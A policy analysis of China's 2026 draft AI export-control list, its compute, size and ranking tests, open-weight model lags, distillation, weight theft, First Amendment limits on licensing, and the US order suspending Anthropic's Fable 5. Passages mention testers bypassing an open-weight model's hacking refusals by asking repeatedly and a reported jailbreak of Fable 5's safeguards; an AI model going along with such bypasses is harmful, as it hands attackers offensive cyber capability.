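On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, which combines several kinds of definition. It proposes to add 40 technologies to the catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. Of the 40, 14 would be banned from export and 26 restricted.

The draft puts "core" large models under the ban and "important" ones under the restrictions, researcher Zhao Qiuyan told Global Times. The ban covers models trained on China's core data and then offered as a service, according to 华尔街见闻. Core data is the most sensitive class under China's 2021 Data Security Law, which defines it broadly as data bearing on national security, the lifelines of the economy and major public interests.

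The draft also has three tests, which seem to define the "important" models. A model qualifies if its training took 10²⁶ operations, if it has two trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the top ten in the world.

The table lists the main AI provisions, including the exceptions that Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) summarises in English.

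| Treatment | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Banned | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code; models trained on core data and offered as a service; high-performance agents built specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
| Restricted (licence needed) | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities; models that meet one of the three tests; design of AI chips with stacked components; some information processing, including voice identification |
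| Restricted, but with an automatic licence or similar | Open-source releases; Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad; having chips made abroad; joint research using foreign resources; work on international standards |
| Not covered | Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers; use through an API, app, website or online software service; small versions of models that run on a user's own device |

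A definition based on training data would ban the export of a weak model trained on core data but allow the export of a far stronger one trained on public text. That makes sense if officials mainly want to protect the data, since models sometimes memorise parts of it. But the ban would be hard to enforce, because an inspector who has only the weights cannot reliably tell whether a few secret documents were among trillions of words of training text, and would need the developer's records.

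The rule on agents depends on what an agent is for. An agent built to run a power grid would fall under the ban, while a general office agent that a ministry uses probably would not, even if it were more capable. The rule has the same weakness as the phrase "specially designed", which the United States used in 2020, because general-purpose systems keep getting better at specialised work.

The exception for small models on a user's device lets some weights leave China, since a phone abroad that runs a Chinese model this way has the weights stored on it. Officials evidently accept this for cut-down versions. But a developer can use distillation to give a small model some of a large one's abilities, so the exception may let more capability leave the country than its wording suggests.

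The exclusion of hosted access may not cover banned models. According to 谢 and 黄's report of the ministry's explanation, the spokesperson spoke of companies offering "restricted" models through an API or an app, but did not say whether foreigners may use a model trained on core data in the same way. Most developers can ignore the question because their models would be either restricted or outside the catalogue.

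#### Registration before the list is final

The ministries took comments until 15 November, and no final list had appeared by 5 December. The previous revision took more than six months, from the start of consultation on 2 January 2025 to publication on 15 July (Xinhua, *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*, 2025). At the same pace, the ministries would publish the new catalogue in late April 2027.

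Exporters already have to register, however. The Ministry of Commerce (商务部) requires them to state on its form who they are, who the recipient is, the destination country, the technology and its intended use, and the expected price. They must also register exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the draft list, so developers are already applying criteria that may still change.

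At least two companies have registered quickly. By 22 October the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open-source releases and licensing abroad, according to a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster and quoted in 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). MiniMax's registration covers some models it has not released yet, 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reports.

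The account presented this as proof that companies can continue commercialising "as usual", as translated in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). The cases of two prominent companies in the first week are weak evidence of how officials will treat a small firm, or a sale to a buyer they distrust. Registration also only requires companies to inform officials. Its more lasting effect may be to show the ministry what technology companies are trying to export, which the ministry said it wanted to learn. Officials could then see whom each threshold would affect before they settle the final numbers.

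### Three models put through the tests

A common estimate of training compute is

compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, a model performs about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to adjust its parameters based on the error. Multiplying these six operations by the number of active parameters and the number of tokens usually gives a close estimate of the total. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.79 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵.

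A dense model uses every parameter for every token. A sparse model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so it can have an enormous number of parameters without needing a proportional amount of compute. The three models in the table are invented. In this example, the small sparse model ranks eighth in the world and the other two are outside the top ten.

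| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Chinese test it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 400 billion | 400 billion | 45 trillion | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | Compute |
| Large sparse | 2.2 trillion | 60 billion | 40 trillion | 1.44 × 10²⁵ | Size |
| Small sparse | 600 billion | 40 billion | 30 trillion | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | Rank |

The Diffusion Rule would have covered only the dense model, and only if its weights were closed and nobody had published the weights of a stronger model. Its developer could have avoided the rule, with almost no loss in the model's quality, by training on 41 trillion tokens instead of 45 trillion, which would have reduced the compute to 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

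The large sparse model would have to be trained on about 278 trillion tokens, seven times as many as it was, to reach the compute threshold. The small model used the least compute and is far below both numerical thresholds, yet it ranks highest of the three, since better training can make up for less compute.

China restricts any model that meets even one of its three tests. This makes the restrictions harder to evade, but it also covers more models that don't matter much, such as a huge but badly trained one. The automatic licences reduce the harm from including such models.

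### How well would each test work?

#### Training compute

Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins, so they can find out early whether they will need a licence. Officials can also check a developer's claims about compute against its chip count and electricity use. But the weights contain no record of the compute used to train them, so someone inspecting a file at the border could not tell how much was used.

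A fixed threshold also misses more of the models it was meant to cover as training methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer in January 2027 could match a January 2025 model trained with 10²⁶ operations using an eighth of the compute, or 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations. That is slightly less than the large sparse model used. The halving time could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, but even at 14 months the compute needed would fall by more than two-thirds in two years.

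China's ministries have not updated their catalogue nearly often enough to keep up. They issued it in 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025, according to the commerce ministry's July 2025 statement. The 2020 revision is best known for adding the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses. The ministries now promise to adjust the list dynamically. American officials repeatedly raised the threshold for computers because ordinary machines got faster. But as methods improve, developers need less compute to build a model of the same ability, so officials would have to lower a compute threshold to keep covering such models. More and more developers would then need licences for models that are no longer special.

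The formula also covers only the main training run. Developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. If the small sparse model generated 100 trillion tokens in these attempts, at two operations per active parameter for each token, that would take 8 × 10²⁴ operations, more than its main training run. A developer near the threshold would want to know whether failed attempts count towards it.

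The test does not cover compute spent after training, when people use the model. A user can get better results from the same weights by letting the model reason for longer, or by running many copies and keeping the best answer. The weights are therefore more useful to a buyer with 50,000 chips than to one with 50. Licensing officials have good reason to consider the recipient's computing power as well as the compute used to train the model.

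For now, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations is difficult but possible for Chinese developers to reach. Huawei's Horinger campus, which has the estimated equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, could do that much training in about five weeks at 40 per cent of peak speed, but Huawei would have to make its other customers wait.

#### Number of parameters

Size is the easiest of the three to check, because anyone with the weights file can count the parameters in minutes. A size threshold would also cover the very large models that some Chinese companies build. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the world's largest open-weight model at the time, according to 科技日报's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026). The draft does not cover Kimi K3, because it is already public, but it would cover an unreleased successor of the same size.

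But developers choose the number of parameters for convenience as much as for ability. A company that wanted to stay under two trillion could use fewer experts and train them for longer. A sparse model with 1.9 trillion parameters might be nearly indistinguishable from one with 2.2 trillion. Chinese developers would then design models around an export rule, much as Nvidia designed chips around the American ones. The rule would still burden developers somewhat, but it would do little to keep capable models in the country.

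#### World ranking

Ranking is the only one of the three tests based on results. It also updates automatically, because a model drops out when ten others overtake it. That suits a government that wants to protect a technology only while it is valuable. Because the list is limited to ten models, it can never grow to cover the whole industry.

But the result depends on who ranks the models and by what measure. 证券日报's *中国AI大模型词元调用量连续稳居全球首位* (2026) reports that Chinese models had the highest usage in the world on OpenRouter, a service through which programmers reach many companies' models. A ranking by usage would include several cheap and popular Chinese models, while one based on difficult mathematics problems might include fewer. DeepSeek could move up a usage ranking just by cutting its prices, as it did in September.

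Companies can also influence rankings of quality. Before releasing Llama 4 in 2025, Meta privately tested 27 versions on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. Meta wanted a high ranking, but an export rule based on such rankings would give companies a reason to want a lower one. A developer could get it by submitting a weaker version or none at all. Most won't, because a high ranking attracts customers and investors. The temptation would be strongest for a company ranked ninth or tenth that was close to selling its technology abroad.

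A developer's ranking can also change through no action of its own. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June, the models below them would have moved up on any list of models then available. A company ranked twelfth when it negotiated a foreign licence could be in the top ten by the time it signed.

A more basic problem is that a new model has no public ranking until people can try it. If the developer publishes the weights on the first day, anyone can download them before a ranking exists, and the draft does not cover technology that is already public. The ranking test will therefore matter mostly for closed models, which people can first try online and the developer may later want to install on a foreign customer's servers. Even then, blocking the export of a model ranked ninth achieves little if a foreign buyer can get one of the eight ranked above it.

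#### Testing for specific abilities

Officials could instead test what a model can do, such as whether it can find an unknown flaw in widely used software and write a program to exploit it. This would more directly measure the abilities they fear. It would also catch a small model that is mediocre at everything except hacking, which would meet none of the Chinese tests. The draft covers such models by listing malicious-code generation and vulnerability discovery separately, by function.

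Ability tests are slower and easier to dispute. A model may fail a task with simple tools but succeed with better ones, and a developer that wants a licence has little reason to supply the better ones. Foreign governments would also object to a test whose questions and results they could not see.

A sensible arrangement would probably use compute and size as a simple first screen, then test the few models that exceed the threshold. It would also need a way to catch small models that show worrying abilities. China's ranking test partly does this, but it picks out models that are good in general, and a model that is dangerous in one narrow area may not rank at all.

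### What the Chinese government wants from the list

The commerce ministry justified the AI entries mainly on security grounds, and its spokesperson warned that non-state groups or other hostile parties might obtain AI that writes malicious code. The ministry also said it wanted to support open-source AI and international cooperation. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the ministry said the revision was routine and targeted no country.

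The 2026 draft is "routine" in procedure but hardly in scale. It would add 40 technologies, whereas the 2025 revision added one and removed three, two of them for controlling conditions inside buildings. The claim that the draft does not target particular countries is fairer, since it applies to exports anywhere, though the ministry promises easier treatment for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed.

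Chinese experts have been more open about economic motives. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that updating the catalogue helps stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technology. In China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), the lawyer Ren Qing said the approach would protect "national security and development interests". Both spoke to state-owned newspapers, so their comments are better evidence of how the government wants people to understand the policy than of independent opinion.

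Foreign coverage has put more weight on rivalry with Washington. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the draft as part of an effort to withhold tools that matter for geopolitical competition. It also reports that officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July about limiting foreigners' access to China's best models. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) cites a Financial Times report of similar consultations that month. The October draft does not restrict hosted access, so the government seems to have chosen a milder option than one it had considered. Company lobbying may be the reason, as the ministry says it listened to the main firms.

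Others see the draft mainly as a way of supervising exports. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) argues that Beijing wants to control how its technology goes abroad without stopping it. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) expects companies to face "more clearly defined" restrictions. Some companies may welcome clearer rules. The founder of an AI start-up told 财联社 that small firms previously had to guess the legal limits and held back from foreign business to be safe.

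The draft contains evidence of more than one motive. It restricts leading general-purpose models that pose no particular threat, which suggests that officials want to protect something valuable. But its outright ban covers AI technology for malicious code, core data and sensitive government uses, where the concern is clearly security. It would also grant an automatic licence to a company that wants to publish a leading model's weights, which would give foreign rivals the whole model free. A government that mainly wanted to deny rivals the value of its models would be unlikely to allow that. The draft better protects what companies don't publish, such as training methods and the weights of closed models.

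## Models whose weights are already public

China's draft leaves out technology that is already public, and the American rule of January 2025 left out published weights. Both governments were accepting that, although a provider can close a customer's account, nobody can recall a file that people all over the world have copied. The UK government's AI Security Institute noted in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that developers who publish weights also permanently lose the ability to monitor users or improve safeguards. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, the institute's testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

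Restricting a closed model can keep its abilities from foreigners only until someone publishes the weights of a model that matches it. Several groups have tried to measure how long that takes.

### How long until an equivalent appears?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, using an index that scores models from different years on one scale. Each open-weight model's lag is the number of days between a publicly available closed model first reaching its score and the release of its weights. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days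 behind.

The 64-day figure is the better guide to how long a control lasts. If Washington had blocked every export of Fable 5.1 from its launch, foreigners could still have downloaded Moonshot's Kimi, which had the same score, about two months later. They could have used Kimi online sooner, since Moonshot launched it in October, before publishing the weights. Earlier lags at release ranged from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1, so Kimi's short lag may be partly due to lucky timing.

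The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry) uses a cyber-only version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the best open-weight model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). That put it six to seven months behind. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

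AISI based its July estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on its own tests. Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on 70 short tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. The institute treats the second result as weaker evidence because it had only a few such simulations. Its estimate for most of 2025 had been six to ten months.

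Public benchmarks may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are, because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. The study *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Whether an open model is a good substitute also depends on what the buyer needs it for. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged the same model significantly worse at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American ones. It may therefore be good enough for an office that wants help with documents, but probably not for an intelligence agency.

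The table applies the earlier test, *q* × *V* × *L* > *C*, to these gaps. It uses the same illustrative values for the share of access blocked (*q* = 0.6), the rival's monthly gain (*V* = 10) and the cost (*C* = 25), so a control passes only if the lead (*L*) exceeds about 4.2 months.

| Gap | Months | Gain denied | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out (Raschka) | 2.1 | 12.6 | No |
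| General ability, on 3 December (Raschka) | 3 | 18 | No |
| Cyber ability, in October (Barry) | 6.5 | 39 | Yes |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 9 | 54 | Yes |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap in general ability since January 2026 at four months, just short of the threshold. The case for a control is clearly stronger in cybersecurity, where a month's lead is probably also worth more to a rival than in office work.

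AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi was the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level, although neither model completed the hardest simulation. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in early June, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in early November. Even if the American ban ordered in June had been permanent, it would have kept comparable cyber abilities out of foreign hands for only about five months.

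All of these estimates compare open models with publicly available closed ones. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer shares its unreleased models with its own government, that government's lead over anyone relying on downloadable models is longer than the measured gap.

#### What defenders can do with a few months

AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Even a short delay therefore has some value if companies use it, but they often install fixes slowly. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 used published fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

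The companies that oppose restrictions think broad access helps defenders more than attackers. More than 20 of them signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that points out that open-source software already supports most of the internet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the opposite seemed at least as likely, especially in biology, where designing a defence against a new virus could take years. The October disclosures of serious software flaws led Lambert, a prominent advocate of open models, to reconsider the cyber risks in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). His best guess was still that people were working harder to patch the internet, and he took reports of overstretched response teams as a sign that the system was working.

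### Distillation and theft

A rival can also get some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the closed model's answers, without waiting for anyone to publish an equivalent. This saves computing power because the stronger model has already done the difficult search for good answers.

In February 2026 Anthropic said it had found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens. Training a model with 40 billion active parameters on that much text takes about 8 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a ten-thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold in China's draft, so it would barely count toward a limit on training compute.

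Amodei argues that distillation can't give China models equal to America's, but can bring it within a few months of them. His company, Anthropic, has a commercial interest in that argument. Skilled engineers and smuggled chips would also narrow the gap, so its size alone can't show whether he is right. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also accuses Chinese developers of distilling American models.

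The companies behind the open letter reject the charge that Kimi was built on stolen material. According to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, they want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful copying rather than sweeping limits on distillation, which every major laboratory uses. Their objection to sweeping limits is reasonable, because developers routinely distil their own large models into small ones. But a provider that sues over fake accounts has little hope of collecting damages from a company in Beijing, and its claim to own its model's answers may be weak because American copyright protects only human authorship.

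In July, American officials considered stopping American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei opposed this, arguing that people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. A ban would have somewhat reduced the Chinese developers' American income, but would not have stopped them from distilling.

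#### Stealing the weights themselves

Anyone who steals a model's weights has the whole model, and a government that steals them has good reason to keep the theft secret. A two-terabyte weights file takes about 27 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, so some developers limit how quickly data can leave the machines that hold their weights. At 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take more than 18 days, which would give security staff a fair chance of noticing.

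The best-known leaks came from people the developer had trusted. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In early 2024 an employee of a customer of Mistral, a French developer, leaked one of Mistral's models. An export licence for a foreign customer's servers therefore adds another place where the weights can leak, even if the customer is honest.

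Governments mostly respond to theft with criminal law. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI chips and data centres. Ding had copied the files in 2022 and 2023. A conviction may deter others, but one that comes three years after the theft is too late to protect technology whose lead lasts only months.

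### Where export controls can still act

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. The published file is a poor chokepoint, partly because American export regulations generally don't apply to technology and software that anyone can freely obtain. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, think China is partly exploiting this lack of American legal tools by supporting open weights.

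Restricting the supply of chips is the most promising approach, because developers need chips to train a model before they can publish it. Amodei also argues that denying China chips hampers the training of models that American law can't otherwise reach. The November rule on rented chips extends this approach to data centres abroad. Neither measure affects models already published, so any benefit will appear only in later ones.

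Controls on the chips needed to run a published model are much less useful. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 20 of them, in three ordinary servers, can hold the model. Even the November rule lets a Chinese company rent far more computing power than that without a licence. Controls could still limit how many people a rival serves with the model, or how many copies it runs at once in an attack.

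Governments can also target the developer. The United States put Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, on its Entity List in January 2025, which made it harder for the company to buy American technology. The listing may have slowed Z.ai down, but the company has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

Developers increasingly offer a model online before they publish its weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The interval gives governments a last chance to test the model and object, but only the developer's own government can use it effectively.

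This leaves Washington in a weak position, because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). An American rule against publishing strong models might have stopped Ergo's release in December, but it would have denied foreigners almost nothing, because they could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that impede American open-weight developers potentially the greatest single threat to the country's lead. That seems exaggerated while the strongest American models are closed, but a rule that restrained only American publishers would help their Chinese competitors.

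### Are developers publishing less?

If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, substitutes would become scarcer and American controls would last longer. Beijing could order them to stop. According to a Reuters report cited by CNAS, the commerce ministry discussed options with developers in July that went as far as a ban on public release. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October, treats the draft export list as a sign that China may be moving away from its longstanding support for open weights.

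Cheung and Wang expect a milder change, in which Beijing lets developers release basic models freely, reviews frontier models for security, and keeps only the most sensitive ones at home. They say China would not want to stop publishing altogether, because open weights help make up for its shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers a common set of models to design for.

Developers' actions since July fit this milder account. In August Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). By late September Hedlin listed it among the open-weight models, so the restriction lasted six weeks at most. Moonshot then published Kimi K3.1 Pro three weeks after the draft list appeared. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* argues that Beijing could have blocked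 DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it cannot have considered their release an unacceptable risk. Officials might change their minds after a serious attack on China that used a Chinese model.

Meta was for years the main publisher of large open-weight models in the United States. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes an assessment from the spring of 2026 that a new Meta model was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. But Mozilla reports that a major American laboratory returned to open weights over the summer, and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December. There is little sign so far that developers in either country are giving up on open weights, though they seem to be delaying some releases and holding back a few models, which might keep a control useful for weeks longer.

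### Are weights speech?

A US government that wanted to license the publication of weights would have to deal with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech. Court cases about encryption gave source code some protection because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning is harder to apply to weights, because training produces them and nobody can read them as a programmer reads code. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them and learn things about how a model works that they couldn't learn from its answers.

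Courts could also accept that weights are speech and still allow a good deal of regulation. In 2001 a federal appeals court agreed that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the law was aimed at what the program did. Under the usual test for such laws, the government needs a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and may not burden much more speech than necessary. Preventing cyberattacks would easily count as a substantial interest. The second requirement would be harder to meet for a rule covering every large model than for one covering only models that had shown dangerous abilities in tests.

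Publishing a model's weights for everyone looks much more like speech than selling a copy of closed weights to one foreign customer, which looks like ordinary trade. Constitutional protection is therefore probably strongest for publication, which also carries the greatest practical risk because, unlike a sale, it cannot be undone.

#### What a licensing system would need

Vagle proposes that any licensing system for weights include First Amendment protections from the start, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. Older Supreme Court cases suggest what these might involve. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) required film censors to decide within a short, fixed time. To stop a film, they had to go to court themselves and prove their case, and the court had to rule promptly. Other decisions require definite standards, so that officials can't refuse permission just because they dislike the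 applicant.

American export licensing falls well short of this. Officials have up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President. By Raschka's measure, an open-weight model with the same score as Fable 5.1 appeared after 64 days, so an approval could come too late to matter. ECRA, the main export statute, also exempts Commerce's decisions from the law companies ordinarily use to challenge agencies in court, although they can still bring constitutional claims. An unpublished letter like the one to Anthropic gives other developers no standard to follow.

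Under a system closer to *Freedman*, officials might test only models above a published capability threshold and have perhaps 30 days to act. If they missed the deadline, the developer could publish the weights. To block a release, officials would have to persuade a judge, in a closed hearing if the evidence was dangerous. They would also have to show that no comparable weights were already available, since otherwise the restriction would achieve nothing and be hard to defend as necessary.

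Officials have reason to object to such protections. If weights aren't speech, the government would be giving developers rights that the Constitution doesn't require. Judges would have to assess disputed test results within weeks, and a judge who wrongly allowed a release could not reverse it. Judge Warren had the same worry about the hydrogen bomb article in 1979. Automatic permission after a missed deadline would be particularly risky if the testing agency were short of staff.

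Civil libertarians might object for the opposite reason. Even with a fair procedure, publishers would still need the government's permission, and once Congress had required a licence for dangerous models, a later government could extend the requirement to others. The Supreme Court may also require fewer procedural safeguards when licensing rules don't depend on content. In 2002 it held that a city issuing permits for large events in its parks did not need the full *Freedman* procedure, and the government would surely argue that the same applies to weights.

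Vagle's approach is still safer for a government that wants its regulation to last. If the government leaves the protections out and a court later decides that weights are speech, that ruling could invalidate the whole system at once, perhaps just as a dangerous model is ready for release.

The First Amendment also complicates controls on foreign weights. Moonshot, the Beijing company that develops Kimi, has no First Amendment rights there, but Americans have a right to receive information from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee asked for it in writing. An American researcher barred from downloading Kimi could rely on that decision if the courts accepted that weights are speech.

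## Restricting who may use a model over the internet

A developer cannot take back published weights, but if it offers only hosted access, it can cut off any user at any time. A government that can compel the provider can therefore have a hosted model withdrawn quickly. The United States first did this in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the order after 18 days, before any court had decided whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

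### The order and its reversal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws.

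Officials were already uneasy about who had access to Anthropic's models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, for access to an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. It also reported that the National Security Agency wanted emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

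Then researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about it. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little financial reason to exaggerate, although it also develops its own models. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

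On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At about 1 p.m., according to a company source, they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", or face civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg story, News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick set no end date and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

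A foreign person here is broadly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident. The order therefore covered foreign students in Boston and some of Anthropic's engineers. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

#### Named partners first, then everyone

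Two weeks later, in another letter dated 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, and to the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list had more than 100 entries, all American companies or federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time. Fable 5 stayed offline.

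The department withdrew the licence requirement altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters saw the letter setting out the terms. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reinstate the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

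Anthropic published a longer list of promises. It would give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and let them test the safeguards before release. It would quickly report to them any serious ways around those safeguards, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry. The executive order of 2 June had only invited developers to submit models for review, but Anthropic was now promising much the same thing under the threat of another licence requirement.

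Some users still had to wait after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad, so the government kept informal control over their access.

### What each side said

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the government's account the day after the order. He said officials had warned Anthropic about the flaw, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called it minor and refused to fix it, according to *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Sacks said the government had then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the problem, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

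Another official told Axios that the order covered only Anthropic because no other company's model had surpassed the bar Mythos set. Any model that reached it would have to go through the administration, the official said, so that the government could first strengthen its own defences.

A further reason, according to Albergotti's source, was that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. That claim rests on one unnamed person. Anthropic said officials had not raised this suspicion in their discussions of the order.

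Anthropic called the flaw narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and said other public models had the same abilities without any bypass. It argued that no developer can yet make safeguards perfect, and that withdrawing models on such grounds would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models had matched what Fable 5 did in Amazon's tests. It also said that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the department that issued the order, had found both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

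The two sides were partly arguing about different risks. Anthropic was describing what the reported flaw had exposed, and the published evidence mostly supports its account. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was far out of proportion. But officials could reasonably worry about what the next flaw might expose. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model, and that only safeguards keep those abilities from Fable 5's users. Nobody had found a way around all the safeguards, but Anthropic expected that someone probably would eventually.

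### The legal grounds

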